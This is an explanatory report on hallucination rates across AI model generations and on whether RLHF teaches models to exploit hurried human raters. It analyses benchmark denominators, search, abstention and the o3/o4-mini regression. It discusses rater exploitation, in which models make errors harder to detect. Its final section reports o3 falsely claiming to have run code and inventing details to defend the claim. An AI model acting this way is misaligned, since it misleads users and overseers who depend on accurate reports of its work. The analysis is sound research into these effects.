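# What hallucination trends across AI model generations show about rater exploitation

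## What do hallucination rates measure, and what is rater exploitation?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which are computer programs that write text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what the letters PGGB stand for, and each confidently gave a different wrong answer.

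Developers and outside testers publish hallucination rates, so anyone can check whether the rates fall from one model to the next. This comparison might miss an effect of how developers train the models. In part of the training, people read a model's answers and mark the ones they prefer, and they sometimes approve an answer that looks right but is wrong. If that happens often enough, training rewards looking right, and a model may end up making errors that people are less likely to notice. Whether this could show up in published rates depends on what the rates count and on where in training developers use human approval.

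### Where human judgement enters training

In pretraining, a network reads a very large body of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). People choose and clean the text, but nobody grades what the model writes. The result is a base model, which isn't yet an assistant. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training, uses a quiz to illustrate this.

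A base model given the question "What is the capital of Italy?" tends to continue with more quiz questions, because quiz questions usually follow one another in its training text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows a strong base model completing a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model gives the right name, then continues with an executive order, a treaty on plant varieties and some facts about the calendar.

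Post-training is all the training after pretraining. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses to sample instructions, called demonstrations. Whoever writes or selects the demonstrations decides what a good response looks like, but no one judges the model's own answers at this stage.

That changes with preference training. Raters, the people who judge model outputs for training, compare answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, usually under time pressure. People are too slow to score every answer a model produces in training, so developers commonly train a reward model to predict the raters' choices. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Some methods that need less compute skip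 the reward model and train the language model directly on the compared pairs. Either way, the model learns from what people preferred, so truth matters only as far as people recognise it. Lambert calls the reward "at best a proxy objective" and describes this stage as largely about style, which is also what a hurried reader can judge most easily.

Verifiable-reward training replaces the rater with a program that checks whether the model's mathematical answer matches the known one, or whether its code passes the tests. Human judgement still enters when people write the answer key or the tests. A model can exploit a badly written test, but a more convincing explanation won't help it do so.

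In practice the stages overlap. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes using verifiable rewards for tasks with an objective check and a learned reward model for prompts with no clear ground truth. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a reinforcement-learning stage that mixed automatic checks with scores from language-model judges, over roughly 100,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat. Such a judge may well share some of the human raters' blind spots, depending on how its makers trained it. So knowing that a model went through a lot of reinforcement learning doesn't tell us how much of its behaviour was shaped by somebody's approval. Outsiders can't check this for most leading models because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, the public knows little about how companies develop them.

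### What counts as rater exploitation

Rater exploitation is a model's learning to win raters' approval through flaws in their judgement, whether or not it intends to mislead. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, set out the mechanism with three quantities:

- *R\** is what the developer really wants, for instance that the answer is correct. Establishing it usually takes experts without a time limit, which costs too much to do at scale.
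- *R*<sup>human</sup> is the rating that an individual person gives in the time available.
- *R*<sup>train</sup> is the automatic score used in training, typically from a reward model that learned from such ratings.

Training increases *R*<sup>train</sup>. Suppose raters overlook subtle errors and prefer assertive, flattering or long answers. A reward model that imitates them learns the same preferences. Training can then increase both *R*<sup>train</sup> and *R*<sup>human</sup> while *R\** stays the same.

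A rater might have three minutes to compare two accounts of an obscure treaty. One gives an exact date and cites a letter, both invented, while the other describes the date as uncertain. The rater has no time to look anything up and prefers the exact one. If enough comparisons go this way, training rewards invented precision, even though nobody involved has done anything unusual.

Some exploits raise an automatic score but don't fool people. Wen and colleagues mention a summarising model that exploited a measure of word overlap and produced summaries people could barely read. A developer who reads a few of those summaries will see the problem. Rater exploitation is harder to catch because the bad answer still looks good to a human reader.

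A model can also hallucinate because it doesn't know a fact. Kalai and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, a pretrained model's hallucination rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Pretraining happens before raters see any of the model's answers, so these errors can't be an adaptation to raters.

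A model that lacks a fact can still abstain, that is, decline to give a specific answer. Guessing is the choice to answer anyway, and accuracy-only grading (a point for a correct answer, nothing for an error or an abstention) encourages it. The difference between guessing and rater exploitation lies in which answers earn the reward, and a little algebra makes it plain. Let *p* be the probability that an answer is right and *d* the detection rate, the share of errors that the rater recognises as errors. Assume that the rater approves every correct answer and every error that slips by. Then the expected reward for answering is

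- *p* with an answer key, and
- *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) with a rater.

A guess with a 10% chance of being right (*p* = 0.10) gets an average reward of 0.10 when graded against an answer key. With a rater who catches 70% of errors (*d* = 0.70), the average reward is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37. If the model learns to phrase its guesses so that the same rater catches only 30% of errors, the average rises to 0.73, even though the model has learned no new facts. A model can therefore raise its reward by knowing more, which raises *p*, or by rater exploitation, which lowers *d* by making errors harder to spot.

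A model deceives intentionally only if it in some sense represents its answer as false and gives it in order to produce a false belief. Rater exploitation requires only that training strengthens whatever won approval before, so the wrong answer may be the model's best guess, delivered in a manner that past raters found convincing. Wen and colleagues call the effect they study "unintended", meaning that the developers did not intend it. They contrast it with experiments in which researchers deliberately induced misleading behaviour through prompts, hidden triggers or deliberately flawed rewards.

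These causes can all contribute to the same wrong answer. For example, a model may lack a fact, guess instead of abstaining, and surround the guess with reassuring detail. The benchmark counts this as one error, without separating the causes.

### Three outcomes and three hallucination rates

A model can answer a factual question correctly, answer it wrongly, or abstain. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark that sorts responses to 4,326 short questions into these three categories. One of its questions is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, "Virgil van Dijk" is wrong, and "I don't know" counts as not attempted.

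From these outcomes testers can compute a hallucination rate in three ways. The number of wrong answers is always on top. What goes underneath varies. Suppose that a model faces 100 questions, gets 50 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30:

- As a share of all questions, its rate is 20/100, or 20%.
- As a share of attempted questions, it is 20/70, or 29%.
- As a share of questions not answered correctly, it is 20/50, or 40%.

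All three denominators are in use. Kalai and colleagues divide the number of incorrect responses by the number of questions. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark built from a database of linked facts, divides by the number of questions minus abstentions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, divide by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partially correctly. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* describes its hallucination rate as "checking how often the model hallucinated", which would fit any of the three.

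The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. The table applies all three denominators to SimpleQA results. Wei and colleagues report the splits for Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o, and Kalai and colleagues report those for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. The last three columns are calculated from the others.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of attempted | Wrong, of not correct |
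|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 50% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1% | 19.6% | 75.3% | 20% | 79% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 61% | 61% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 21% | 57% | 25% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 77% | 79% | 97% |

Claude 3 Haiku hallucinates about a third as often as GPT-4o across all questions, but more often across the questions each model attempted, because Haiku attempted few and got most of them wrong. The first rate shows how often a user can expect a false answer, and the second shows how far to trust the answers a model gives. A third rate counts only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. This rate can look reassuringly low for a model with low accuracy. Jackson and colleagues report a rate of 26% for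 Claude 4.5 Haiku with an accuracy of 16%, which works out to about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, more than it got right.

The last of these rates can also rise while a model improves, so a chart of that rate alone can mislead. If the invented model's successor gets 70 right and 15 wrong and abstains on 15, its errors fall from 20% to 15% of all questions and from 29% to 18% of attempted ones, but rise from 40% to 50% of questions not answered correctly.

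Even the count of wrong answers depends on the grading rules and the instructions given to the model. Under the rules of Wei and colleagues, an answer that contradicts the reference is wrong even if the model hedges, so naming both Weghorst and van Dijk counts as an error. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the benchmark, grades a hedged answer as not attempted if it lists several candidates without committing to one. Instructions to the model affect the count far more. In the test behind the table, GPT-5-mini was told nothing about scoring. When Kalai and colleagues told the same model that abstaining would earn nothing, its abstentions dropped from 63.2% to 1.5% of all questions and its errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

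### The errors that raters miss

None of these rates involves a rater. The grader in SimpleQA sees the reference answer next to the model's answer, so a persuasive tone should gain the model nothing. (The protection isn't perfect. Kalai and colleagues point out that language-model graders sometimes pass long incorrect answers, even in mathematics.) A rater in preference training often has no reference answer to look at. What slips past the rater is an undetected error, an error that the rater accepts as correct, and its frequency follows from two quantities:

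**undetected errors = error rate × (1 − detection rate)**

Benchmarks measure how often a model makes errors. Rater exploitation concerns how often raters detect those errors, and a benchmark score contains no information about that. The error rate here must be a share of all questions for the result to be a share of all questions too.

Suppose an older model errs on 20% of questions and raters catch 70% of its errors. They miss the other 30%, so undetected errors occur on 6% of questions. A newer model errs on only 10% of questions, but raters catch just 30% of its errors. They miss the other 70%, so undetected errors occur on 7% of questions. The published hallucination rate has halved, but a person relying on the raters' judgement would accept slightly more falsehoods than before.

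This possibility has some support, since Wen and colleagues found that the error detection rate fell after preference training. But a lower rate has other possible causes. A better model may have stopped making blatant errors, leaving only the subtle ones.

We can firmly infer from a large enough fall in the error rate that undetected errors also became less frequent, because their rate can't exceed the total error rate. If the newer model's error rate had fallen to 5%, its rate of undetected errors would be at most 5%, below the earlier 6%, even if raters caught nothing. Raters initially missed 30% of errors and can't miss more than 100%, so the share they miss can grow by a factor of 3.3 at most. If the error rate falls by more than that factor, the rate of undetected errors must fall too.

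However, this inference requires the earlier detection rate, which hallucination benchmarks don't provide. If raters had caught 95% of the older model's errors, only 1% of its answers would have been undetected errors, and a fall in the error rate to 5% would not guarantee fewer undetected errors. The inference also concerns only the number of undetected errors, not their cause. A model with a 5% error rate and a detection rate of zero might have exploited its raters thoroughly and still mislead people less often than its predecessor.

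The comparison holds only if both models answer the same questions under the same instructions. The raters must also be the same, or at least equally skilled, with the same time and tools. "Error" must mean the same thing throughout, including how hedged answers are graded. At low error rates, the quality of the answer key also matters. Wei and colleagues estimate that around 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, which is large relative to a measured error rate of 5%.

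The error rate and the detection rate must also come from the same kind of answers before they can be multiplied. SimpleQA consists of short questions with a single indisputable answer, while raters also judge long responses that may contain dozens of claims. Wei and colleagues leave open whether accuracy on short answers carries over to long ones. Multiplying an error rate from one kind by a detection rate from the other would give a number that doesn't describe either kind.

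## Have hallucination rates fallen from one model generation to the next?

Hallucination rates have mostly fallen, if the rate is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly. OpenAI's newer models answer more questions correctly, while those of xAI and Google mainly abstain more. On questions that a web search can settle, search accounts for most of the improvement. Over the same period, among the questions they don't answer correctly, OpenAI's models have become more likely to give a wrong answer than to abstain.

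Each comparison has to stay within one test, because the questions, the grader and the denominator all change from one test to another.

### Short questions, with and without search

SimpleQA dates from 2024, so it covers several model generations. According to an online summary of the *SimpleQA* paper, people browsed the web to write the questions, and two of them had to agree independently on each answer to help make the answer key accurate. A third person's answers matched on 94.4% of a sample of 1,000 questions.

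Models with web search now score close to the maximum on SimpleQA. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly from memory. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of 90% for a search version of GPT-4o and 95.1% for GPT-5-thinking with search. (GPT-5-thinking is GPT-5 in the mode that writes out its reasoning before it answers.) The 2024 model therefore gained about 52 points with search, and the new generation added about five more. OpenAI may have trained the search version differently in other ways too, so search may not account for the whole 52-point gain. If around 3% of the questions are faulty, scores can't rise much above 95%, which makes SimpleQA with search a poor way to compare good models.

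When models can't use search, their scores on the test still differ, but their error rates haven't fallen steadily from one generation to the next. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model from 2025, was wrong more often than the older GPT-4o.

Google's FACTS benchmark tests recall and search separately. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.4% of questions correctly from memory, GPT-5 55.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 30.6%. On the search part, they scored 83.8%, 77.7% and 73.2%. The gap between the best and worst scores was 46 points from memory and 11 with search. The two parts use different questions, so the gains can't be attributed to search alone, but a model that can look things up depends much less on what it remembers.

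These figures are accuracies, so they don't show whether a model got the other questions wrong or declined to answer them. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 30.6%, and the remaining 69.4% could be mostly errors or mostly abstentions. To distinguish the two, a test has to report how many answers were right and how many were wrong.

### Recall without search: more knowledge or more abstention?

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, does publish both for its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The benchmark has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Models answer without web search, and another language model grades the answers.

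Artificial Analysis calculates its hallucination rate by dividing a model's wrong answers by all the questions it did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. A model that abstained on everything would therefore get a perfect 0%. Something close to this happened at one point in 2026, when a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the company's leaderboard, at 1%. For this reason, the company also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

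The table converts the published rates for three developers' models into shares of all questions. All scores come from the first version of the test. Jackson and colleagues give the figures for GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. The accuracy figures for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rate for Grok 4.20 come from Artificial Analysis. The hallucination rates of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are less certain because they come from a secondary source, the website Live in the Future. The row for Gemini 3 Pro is calculated from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, which reports a net score of 13 and an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's.

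| Model | Correct | Wrong, of not correct | Wrong, of all | Abstained or partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 (extra-high effort) | 57% | 86% | 37% | 6% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 22% |
| Grok 4.20 (updated version) | at most 56% | 17% | at most 17% | at least 36% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | about 85% | about 40% | about 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | about 23% | about 23% |

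From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the published hallucination rate rose from 81% to 86%, but wrong answers fell from 49% to 37% of all questions. GPT-5.5 answered 18 percentage points more of the questions correctly and abstained less often, so the whole drop in wrong answers came from greater knowledge, though some of it may be due to the higher effort setting. GPT-5.5 lacks the knowledge to answer less often than GPT-5, but when it does, it is at least as likely to give a wrong answer.

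Live in the Future draws a much gloomier conclusion from the same numbers because it miscalculates the ratio of confident wrong answers to right ones. It divides 86 by 57 to get 1.51, but 86% is a share of the questions not answered correctly, while 57% is a share of all questions. About 37% of all questions got confident wrong answers, so the correct ratio is 37 to 57, or about 0.65.

xAI's models changed in a different way. The accuracy of Grok 4.20 wasn't among the three highest on the leaderboard, so it was at most 56%. That is enough to bound the other columns. A model that is wrong on 17% of the questions it doesn't get right can't be wrong on more than 17% of all questions, whatever its accuracy, so errors at least halved from Grok 4's 39%. And if at least 44% of the questions weren't answered correctly, then at least 36% of all questions ended in an abstention or a partly correct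 answer, up from 22%. Grok 4.20 may also have known more than Grok 4. The bounds don't settle that, but they do establish that it held back much more often.

For Google's models the change was almost entirely abstention. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro, and its errors fell by nearly half as a share of all questions. (The accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro appears as 56% on a later leaderboard, which would make its successor very slightly less accurate.)

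By the spring of 2026, two models with similar accuracy could behave very differently when they lacked an answer. When the test came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) had already attributed Anthropic's high position to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to accuracy. xAI's models later moved towards Anthropic's pattern of low hallucination, but OpenAI's did not.

In March 2026 the leaderboard listed a hallucination rate of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus, which had scored 48% at launch. The 0% seems much more likely to be a listing error than a real result. Artificial Analysis (2026) also upgraded its grader models in August, so scores from before and after that date may not be strictly comparable. Every row in the table predates the upgrade.

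In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced its question set with *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dropping questions that had become too easy. Most models score lower as a result, so scores from the two versions can't be joined into one series, but the best scores still indicate improvement. At the end of 2025 the best net score was 13, and only four of the 40 models tested scored above zero. The best score on the harder set is 54. Since the new questions lower most scores, the true improvement at the top is probably larger than the difference between these numbers.

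The contrast between answering and abstaining is even sharper on the new version. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it answers 22% of all questions wrongly, which is 69% of those it doesn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a hallucination rate of 11% and the top net score, 54, which together imply that it gets about 59% right and under 5% wrong, and leaves most of the rest unanswered. Per hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gives nine more correct answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has an even lower hallucination rate, 4%, but its net score implies an accuracy below about 49%.

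Leaks of the public questions into training data can't explain much of the improvement. Artificial Analysis compared net scores on public and private questions across 86 models. The scores differed by 0.2 points on average, and the public questions were slightly harder.

### Long answers with citations

HalluHard, a benchmark by Fan and colleagues, is closer to how people use chatbots and to what raters have to judge. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One question is whether a witness may testify that a defendant had planned to visit his mother a thousand miles away. Another is a request for five libraries in the programming language Scala that perform a particular networking task. A second language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so every conversation has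 three turns. The model under test must cite a source in the text for every factual claim.

To grade an answer, a language model first extracts its individual claims. The judge, GPT-5-mini, then searches the web for the cited source, reads the full text where it can, and checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA contains time-sensitive questions. The SimpleQA paper exists, but it doesn't support the claim because it requires answers that don't change over time.

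In law, research and medicine, the hallucination rate is a share of the claims that the judge could check. It excludes abstentions, so it is close to a share of attempted claims. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues judged only 100 of the opening questions in each of these fields, and five claims from each answer. In programming, a whole response counts as a hallucination if it contains a single invented package, installation command or function. The average over the four fields therefore mixes shares of claims with shares of responses. It is fine for comparing models but doesn't measure how often a user meets a false statement.

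A true claim can also count as a hallucination here. The judge's instructions for legal questions treat a partly supported claim as unsupported, and a wrong year or page number is enough to fail a citation, even if the sentence it supports is true. This partly explains why the rates are so high.

| Model | Average | Law | Medicine | Research | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 52.8% | 92.8% | 91.1% | 50.3% |
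| GPT-5-thinking | 64.8% | 46.9% | 83.8% | 87.3% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 46.4% | 72.7% | 79.4% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 53.8% | 33.5% | 74.0% | 75.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 38.2% | 35.6% | 48.8% | 52.6% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 85.6% | 84.0% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 30.2% | 33.0% | 29.2% | 29.6% | 29.0% |

The average hallucination rate fell from 71.8% for GPT-5 to 53.8% for GPT-5.2-thinking, but that comparison changes both the generation and the mode. The new generation, released four months later, lowered the rate by 13 points with thinking off in both models and by 11 with thinking on in both. Starting from GPT-5, switching to the newer model lowers the rate by 13 points, turning on thinking lowers it by another 5, and adding search lowers it by another 15.6, slightly more than the change of generation.

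The average fall of 11 to 13 points is larger than the margin of error, so it is real, though some of the differences within single fields may be due to chance. Claims from the same conversation tend to be wrong together, so these 1,500 claims contain less information than 1,500 independent claims would. But even if all the claims in a conversation were right or wrong together, the margin of error on the difference would be about 5.5 points either way.

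This is only one comparison between generations, though, because the other models in the study are from roughly the same generation and differ in size or maker. The judge is also from the GPT-5 family and might miss errors typical of that family, but it would probably do so for both GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

A model can also lower its hallucination rate by making fewer claims, but that isn't why thinking helped in law, where Fan and colleagues counted the claims. GPT-5.2 produced 1,267 checkable claims without thinking, with a hallucination rate of 46.4%, and 1,472 at medium effort, with a rate of 33.5%. More thinking doesn't reliably lower the rate further. The rate was 28.8% at low effort and 25.7% at high effort, and for Claude Opus 4.5 the effort setting made almost no difference.

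In the three fields with citations, hallucination rates also rise in later turns of a conversation, and Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappear later. In programming, rates fall in later turns, perhaps because the follow-up questions become narrower.

### Invented sources and misreported ones

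For the question of rater exploitation, the kind of error matters as much as the number. A rater can often discover that a source doesn't exist with a quick search. To find that a real paper doesn't support a sentence, someone has to read the paper. Fan and colleagues report how often each kind occurred in the research questions. Subtracting the failed citations from all hallucinated claims gives the share of claims with a real source and unsupported content:

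| Model, research questions | Citation fails | Real source, unsupported content | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the failed citations for both GPT-5.2-thinking and Claude Opus 4.5. It removed almost no other hallucinations from GPT-5.2-thinking, and about 46% of that model's claims still cited a real source that didn't support them. These hard-to-check errors made up 63% of its hallucinated claims without search and 88% with it. Search cut Claude Opus 4.5's hallucinated claims by about 65% overall and its hard-to-check errors by half, so the hard-to-check share rose from 54% to 76%.

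A rater who sees only the answers would probably detect a smaller share of the errors once search is on. Switching on search doesn't retrain the model, so this shift can't come from the model learning to please raters, even though rater exploitation also predicts a falling detection rate. Fan and colleagues' explanation is that many research papers exist mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the links they found. GPT-5.2 retrieved research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic sources, which are easier to read.

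There is a hint of the same shift between generations, as incorrect references, which are easy to check, seem to have declined faster than hallucinations overall. Fan and colleagues counted 299 incorrect references in GPT-5's answers to the research questions and 166 in GPT-5.2's, a fall of 44%. The overall rate of hallucinated claims on those questions fell by only 13%, from 91.1% to 79.4%. With thinking on, incorrect references fell by 32% and the overall rate by 14%. The comparison is rough because the counts don't adjust for how many references each model gave.

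Training on human approval could produce this pattern if raters penalized invented papers but not misreported ones. The training data could also produce it. Paper titles appear all over the web, while the details appear only in the papers themselves, and Fan and colleagues think this is why models get titles right more often than contents. I would expect a model with more knowledge to show a similar pattern even if it were trained without raters.

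The check on the benchmark's automatic judge shows how hard such errors are for an ordinary rater to catch. Two postgraduate students spent around ten hours examining a little over 120 claims from ten answers. They agreed with each other on 92.5% of the decisions about content. The judge agreed with their consensus on 87.9%, so it was wrong, or at least in the minority, on about one decision in eight. The students took about an hour per answer, while an ordinary rater compares answers in minutes. The benchmark can measure these errors only because it uses an automatic judge instead of a hurried human rater.

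### What developers report about their own models

HalluHard concentrates on obscure material, and ordinary requests produce much lower hallucination rates. Developers can see those requests and publish some figures in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release.

The news site AIgazine reports OpenAI results in which a language model with web access graded responses to prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5 Thinking made incorrect claims in about 1.1% of cases, GPT-5.1 Thinking in 1.5% and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 0.8%. The share of responses with at least one major error rose from 7.3% to 8.8%, then fell to 5.8%.

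The middle model was worse than its predecessor on both measures, and AIgazine's headline improvement of 30 to 40% depends on using that model as the baseline. From GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.2 Thinking, incorrect claims fell by 27% and responses with a major error by 21%. If the grader is sound, these are still real reductions. The rate also fell by 17% between the same two models on HalluHard, which uses very different questions.

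When rates are this low, grader error becomes the main worry. If the grader wrongly marks one correct claim in 200 as false, it adds half a percentage point to every model's rate, which is more than the difference between 1.1% and 0.8%. This error would cancel out in a comparison of two models if it were the same for both, but a newer model that writes more persuasively might well be harder to check. The published rates also can't separate knowledge from caution, since a response that leaves out a doubtful claim scores the same as one that gets it right.

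OpenAI's only reported comparison for its newest flagship uses conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra makes "substantially fewer factual errors" in these conversations than GPT-5.6 Sol, with the largest gains at the lowest reasoning settings. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Fortune (2026) that the card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. Without that number, outsiders cannot calculate the margin of error. The result adds one more model to the downward series, but it relies on OpenAI's own account.

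Abstention matters more in Anthropic's figures. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial rendering of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results on ECLeKTic, a multilingual test of factual knowledge. The model was correct on 32.7% of the questions, unsure on 55.2%, and wrong on 12.1%, the lowest share of wrong answers among the models compared. It was therefore wrong on 27% of the questions it attempted. The rendering describes this as well calibrated, but confirming that would also require knowing how confident the model was in the answers it gave.

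The same card includes a test in which each question assumes something untrue. Mythos Preview rejected the false premise 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made this test harder, so these results can't be compared with those in older cards. The four-point gain over Opus 4.6 is modest for a much more capable model.

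### A series that rose

Tests on news claims run against the general trend. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, compared chatbots in 2024 and 2025 and found that they refused less often and repeated falsehoods more often in 2025. When a chatbot starts answering questions it used to refuse, some of its answers correct the falsehood and others repeat it, so the error count can rise without any loss of knowledge in the model.

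Gemini 3.1 Pro shows the same effect in the opposite direction. It made far fewer errors than its predecessor, with almost no gain in accuracy. In both cases, the error rate changed mostly because of a change in how often the model attempted an answer, which developers can adjust through training or the instructions they give the product.

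## Why did some 2025 reasoning models hallucinate more than their predecessors?

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, were a well-publicised exception to the general fall in hallucination rates. Both are reasoning models (trained to write out a chain of thought before they answer), and in OpenAI's own tests both hallucinated more than the older o1. They answered many questions that o1 had declined. Experiments on smaller models show that reinforcement learning against an answer key can cause this change by itself, with no human approval in the reward. It is harder to establish that this happened to o3, because OpenAI hasn't described in detail how it scored o3's answers during training.

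### What OpenAI measured

The figures come from the system card that OpenAI (2025) published with o3 and o4-mini. It covers SimpleQA and PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on publicly available facts. On PersonQA, o1 had an accuracy of 0.47 and a hallucination rate of 0.16, compared with 0.59 and 0.33 for o3 and 0.36 and 0.48 for o4-mini. The two larger models were closer on SimpleQA, where o1 had an accuracy of 0.47 and a hallucination rate of 0.44, and o3 had 0.49 and 0.51.

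OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do worse, since smaller models have less world knowledge. It attributed o3's hallucinations to the model making "more claims overall", which leads to more correct claims and more false ones, but added that finding the cause would take more research.

Readers can check this explanation by adding each model's accuracy and hallucination rate, which gives the share of questions it attempted if both rates are shares of all questions. OpenAI doesn't say whether they are. They can't both be shares of attempted questions, because they would then add up to 1 for every model, and o1's add up to 0.63 on PersonQA. The hallucination rate also doesn't seem to be a share of the questions not answered correctly. Calculated that way from Kalai and colleagues' results, o4-mini's rate on SimpleQA would be 97%, far above the 79% that OpenAI reports.

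The most natural reading is that both rates are shares of all questions. The abstentions are then whatever remains:

| Test and model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, of attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| PersonQA, o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |
| SimpleQA, o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% | 48% |
| SimpleQA, o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% | 51% |
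| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% | 80% |

On PersonQA, o1 attempted 63% of the questions and o3 attempted 92%. Of that 29-point increase, 12 points were correct answers and 17 were wrong ones. The share of attempted questions answered wrongly also rose, from about 25% to 36%.

OpenAI's hallucination rate may be a share of attempted questions only. In that case, o1 attempted 56% of questions and o3 attempted 88%, and wrong answers rose from 9% to 29% of all questions. The direction is the same as if the rate covered all questions, and the increase in errors is slightly larger.

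At least some of the increase must come from a greater willingness to answer. OpenAI's o1 declined 37% of the questions and o3 declined only 8%, so o3 must have answered at least 29% of the questions that make up the test after o1 had declined them. If o3 handled the other questions as o1 did, its extra answers were right 41% of the time, compared with 75% for the answers o1 gave. We would expect roughly this result if o3 had started answering questions it was less confident about.

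The smaller model, o4-mini, is a clearer example. On PersonQA, its accuracy was 11 percentage points lower than o1's, but it attempted 21 percentage points more of the questions. Less knowledge explains the lower accuracy but not the extra attempts, because a model with less knowledge would attempt fewer questions if it abstained when it should.

The SimpleQA results also fit this account. Since o1 already attempted 91% of the questions, o3 had few abstentions left to turn into answers, which could be why the difference looked minor there.

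These totals can't show how much o3 had learned. It might have learned the answers to another 12% of the questions and guessed wrong on a further 17%. It might also have learned no new answers and guessed on all 29%, with 41% of those guesses correct. Accuracy can rise without any new knowledge. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that abstaining would earn nothing, its accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, although only about 9% of the extra answers were right. A useful test would be to make o1 answer every PersonQA question. If it also got about 59% right, o3's higher accuracy would come mostly from answering more often.

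The totals also say nothing about raters, since an answer key and a hurried person can both reward guessing.

### Invented actions

Some of o3's false statements were about its own actions. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, tested a pre-release version in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025) and found that the model often claimed to have run code when it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation, o3 said it had done a computation on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When users questioned such claims, it often invented more details to defend them.

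Transluce found this more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in its other models, so it looked for causes specific to them. One possible cause is training that rewards only the final outcome, which may encourage a model to guess when it can't solve a task. Another is that the models don't keep their chain of thought from earlier turns. When a user asks how o3 reached an answer, o3 can no longer see that reasoning, and making up a plausible story may be the easiest way to respond. Transluce had no access to the training, so these are hypotheses.

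The second hypothesis can explain why a model invents an account of its earlier reasoning, but not why it makes a false claim in its first answer. Rater exploitation could explain that false claim. A rater who sees only the final answer can't tell whether the code ran, and may well prefer an answer that claims to have checked its result. To separate these causes, researchers would have to train two copies of the same model, one with raters who can see the record of tool use and one with raters who can't.

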